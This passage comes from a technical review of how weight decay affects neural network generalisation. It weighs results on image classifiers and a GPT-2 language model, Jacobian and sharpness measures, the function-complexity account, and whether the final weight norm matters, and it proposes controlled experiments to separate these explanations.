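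| 0.0075 | 37% | 11% | 8% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 34% | 11% | 10% | 13% |

At the smallest learning rate, weight decay did not consistently help. Raising the learning rate alone cut the error from 33% to 13%, and the best combination of learning rate and decay reached 8%. As λ or η increased, ‖J‖ at the averaged weights fell steadily, but test error eventually rose again. A lower ‖J‖ is therefore not always better, which is consistent with a penalty that can become too strong.

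They propose that the product ηλ controls the strength of this regularisation. The CIFAR-10 results support this only over part of the grid. The pairs (η, λ) = (0.001, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.001) have the same product, but their test errors are 34% and 21% respectively. Both runs need on the order of 100,000 steps to lose the influence of their initial weight norm. Training for 100 epochs with batches of 128 would provide only about 39,000, so both runs may have ended before reaching a steady state.

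A second grid, on TinyImageNet, gave a similar U-shaped curve for test error. The best product ηλ is reported as about 0.005, with worse results above it. But 0.005 is the largest product in the grid (η = 0.25, λ = 0.02), so the reported value is probably a misprint.

The most informative comparison is between runs that ended with the same L2-penalised loss. On CIFAR-10, networks were trained at different learning rates for 250 epochs, and then the rate was lowered to 0.001 in all of them. Runs with the same λ ended with the same training cross-entropy and weight norm, and therefore the same penalised loss. Their test errors still differed, and only runs that had started with a large learning rate reached the lowest error. The final penalised loss can't explain that difference, but something earlier in training could.

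The Jacobian measurements taken after lowering the learning rate fit this account less well. In another set of CIFAR-10 runs with λ = 0.0125, ‖J‖ fell as the noisy phase went on, as expected. But runs with larger initial learning rates ended with a larger ‖J‖, the reverse of the ranking for averaged weights. D'Angelo and colleagues suggest that lowering the learning rate and removing decay changed the noise and therefore the solution. If so, the conjecture doesn't yet describe the final weights when the learning rate is cut near the end of training, as is usual.

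Weight decay can help without batch noise. It greatly improved accuracy when Lyu and colleagues trained VGG-11 on full batches. Oscillations at the edge of stability may have had the same effect there as the noise. Batch noise could still matter in ordinary training. Repeating the learning-rate and decay grid at several batch sizes, including the full training set, would test this directly.

### Language models trained for one pass

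Language models make only about one pass through their training data, so they have little opportunity to overfit. When D'Angelo and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights on web text, the gap between training and validation loss stayed near zero whatever the decay strength. Weight decay of 0.1 or 0.3 helped by lowering the final training loss.

They explain this through the size of each step relative to the weights. Under AdamW, keeping the norm small increases this relative size, η/‖w‖. For a simple quadratic problem with a constant learning rate, the expected excess loss after t steps is at most of the order of

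(1 − ημ)ᵗ‖w₀ − w*‖² + ηs²

where μ is the lowest curvature, w₀ and w* are the starting and best weights, and s² limits the variance of the gradient noise. Larger steps shrink the first term faster but increase the second. If ημ doubles from 0.0001 to 0.0002, the factor in the first term after 20,000 steps falls from 0.135 to 0.018. A run with decay can therefore have a higher loss for most of training, then overtake the other run once the schedule cuts the learning rate and reduces the noise.

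D'Angelo and colleagues tested this explanation by training a model without decay and adjusting its learning rate to reproduce the ratio η/‖w‖ of a run with decay. In 32-bit precision, the two runs had the same loss curve throughout training, which supports the explanation. An L2 penalty also gave the same improvement as AdamW's separate decay.

Weight decay also stabilised training in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format commonly used to train language models. With longer passages of text and a learning rate of 0.001, all three bfloat16 runs without decay diverged late in training. Runs with decay remained stable, as did runs without decay in 32-bit precision. A lower learning rate also prevented divergence but slowed training.

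### Complexity of the learned function

Mason-Williams and colleagues propose that networks reach sharper minima when they learn more complex functions. On this view, weight decay can raise sharpness because it leads to a function with a tighter or more structured decision boundary, and that function may also generalise better.

Their clearest experiment uses two concentric circles of points, one for each class. They increased the ratio of the inner radius to the outer one from 0 to 0.9, which narrows the gap between the classes. At each ratio, they trained a three-layer network from 100 starting points for 300 epochs. Every network classified all the training and test points correctly, but both relative flatness and the Fisher-Rao norm rose as the circles moved closer together. Higher sharpness therefore need not mean worse generalisation, even when rescaling the layers can't explain the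 difference.

They also trained networks on partly random labels, which took up to 20,000 epochs. The boundaries became irregular, test accuracy generally fell, and sharpness rose much more than it had with closely spaced circles. High sharpness could therefore come from either a narrow but correct boundary or memorised labels.

The circles experiment does not establish that the boundary's complexity raised sharpness, because closely spaced classes also take longer to fit. Suppose a classifier with a single weight w is trained on one example of each class, at x = 1 and x = −1. Its boundary is at x = 0 for every positive w. Moving the examples to ±0.1 does not move the boundary, but it slows the growth of the logits. After training for t = 10,000, relative flatness is 0.0085 with the examples at ±1 and 0.21 with them at ±0.1, which is 25 times as high. At equal training loss, the two values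 are identical. The networks in the circles experiment all trained for the same number of epochs, so they also need to be compared at equal training loss.

The input Jacobian, J_x, would still rise as the classes moved closer, even at equal training loss. If the outer circle has radius 1, the gap between the classes shrinks from 1 to 0.1, so the network's output must change from one class's value to the other's over a tenth of the distance. Yet test accuracy stays at 100%. So neither the Hessian nor J_x can rank different data sets by how hard it is to generalise on them.

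### Is complexity separate from sharpness?

In the circles experiment, the radius ratio sets the difficulty of the data independently of sharpness. The image-classification experiments with weight decay have no equivalent to this ratio. Mason-Williams and colleagues use "function complexity" for several properties, including the structure of the boundary and the precision needed to represent the function, and acknowledge that they have no formal definition of the term. If higher sharpness is the only evidence that decay produced a more complex function, complexity can't explain the higher sharpness.

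Two of their other results don't fill this gap. The first is that Himmelblau's function, a standard optimisation test, has four equally good minima with Hessian traces from 108 to about 205. Those traces sum second derivatives with respect to the function's two inputs, not the weights of a network that has learned it. The second is that the Fisher-Rao norm rose from 0.031 to 283 in their random-label test on CIFAR-10. They measured the norm with the original labels, most of which differed from the random labels the network had learned. Confident mistakes make the norm large by themselves, so the increase is weak evidence that the network learned a more complex function.

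Weight decay appears to make networks simpler by several measures of complexity that don't depend on the loss Hessian, including J_x. Cheng and colleagues use the function norm, which falls when decay limits the logits. They also test the path norm, found by multiplying the weights along each route from input to output, squaring the products and taking the square root of their sum. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) examines the rank of the weight matrices. Stronger decay reduced the rank, and lower rank was roughly correlated with better generalisation until the rank became too low.

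These measures do not necessarily reflect the shape of the decision boundary. *Training on the Edge of Stability Is Caused by Layerwise Jacobian Alignment* suggests that a more complex boundary may make successive layers amplify the same directions, which would increase sharpness, but it does not test this. To test the complexity explanation of weight decay, an experimenter should choose a measure of boundary complexity in advance, such as how often predictions change along lines between images, and compare runs that differ only in weight decay at equal training loss. The explanation fails if decay raises sharpness without making the boundary more complex.

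### Does the final weight norm matter?

The accounts appear to disagree about the weight norm. D'Angelo and colleagues find different test errors at the same final norm and call that norm "inconsequential". Cheng and colleagues find that the norm can help explain generalisation gaps in networks trained with SGD and weight decay.

Both results can hold because the first compares runs with the same λ, while the second covers networks trained with different decay strengths, learning rates and batch sizes. Across these networks, the norm can reflect how training went without itself affecting predictions. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues say that penalising the weight norm may improve a network even if the norm ranks trained networks poorly.

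The norm of weights before a normalisation layer can matter only by changing the relative size of each training step, as the rescaling experiment of Bjorck and colleagues suggested. The language-model result supports this, since matching η/‖w‖ was enough to match the loss.

A network with scale-invariant weights and a fixed output layer allows a sharper test:

1. Train one run with decay and one without, using the same seed.
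2. Train a third run without decay, adjusting its learning rate at every step so that η/‖w‖² matches the run with decay. For AdamW, match η/‖w‖ instead.
3. Compare test accuracy, J_x and ‖J‖ at equal training loss, after rescaling the weights of all three networks to the same norm.

If the third run matches the accuracy of the first, decay helped through the relative size of the steps, and its smaller final norm was a by-product. We can then use the Jacobians to see how those steps improved the function. If accuracy improves while J_x stays the same, lower sensitivity to the input is not the reason. Likewise, if accuracy improves while ‖J‖ stays the same, lower sensitivity to the weights is not the reason.
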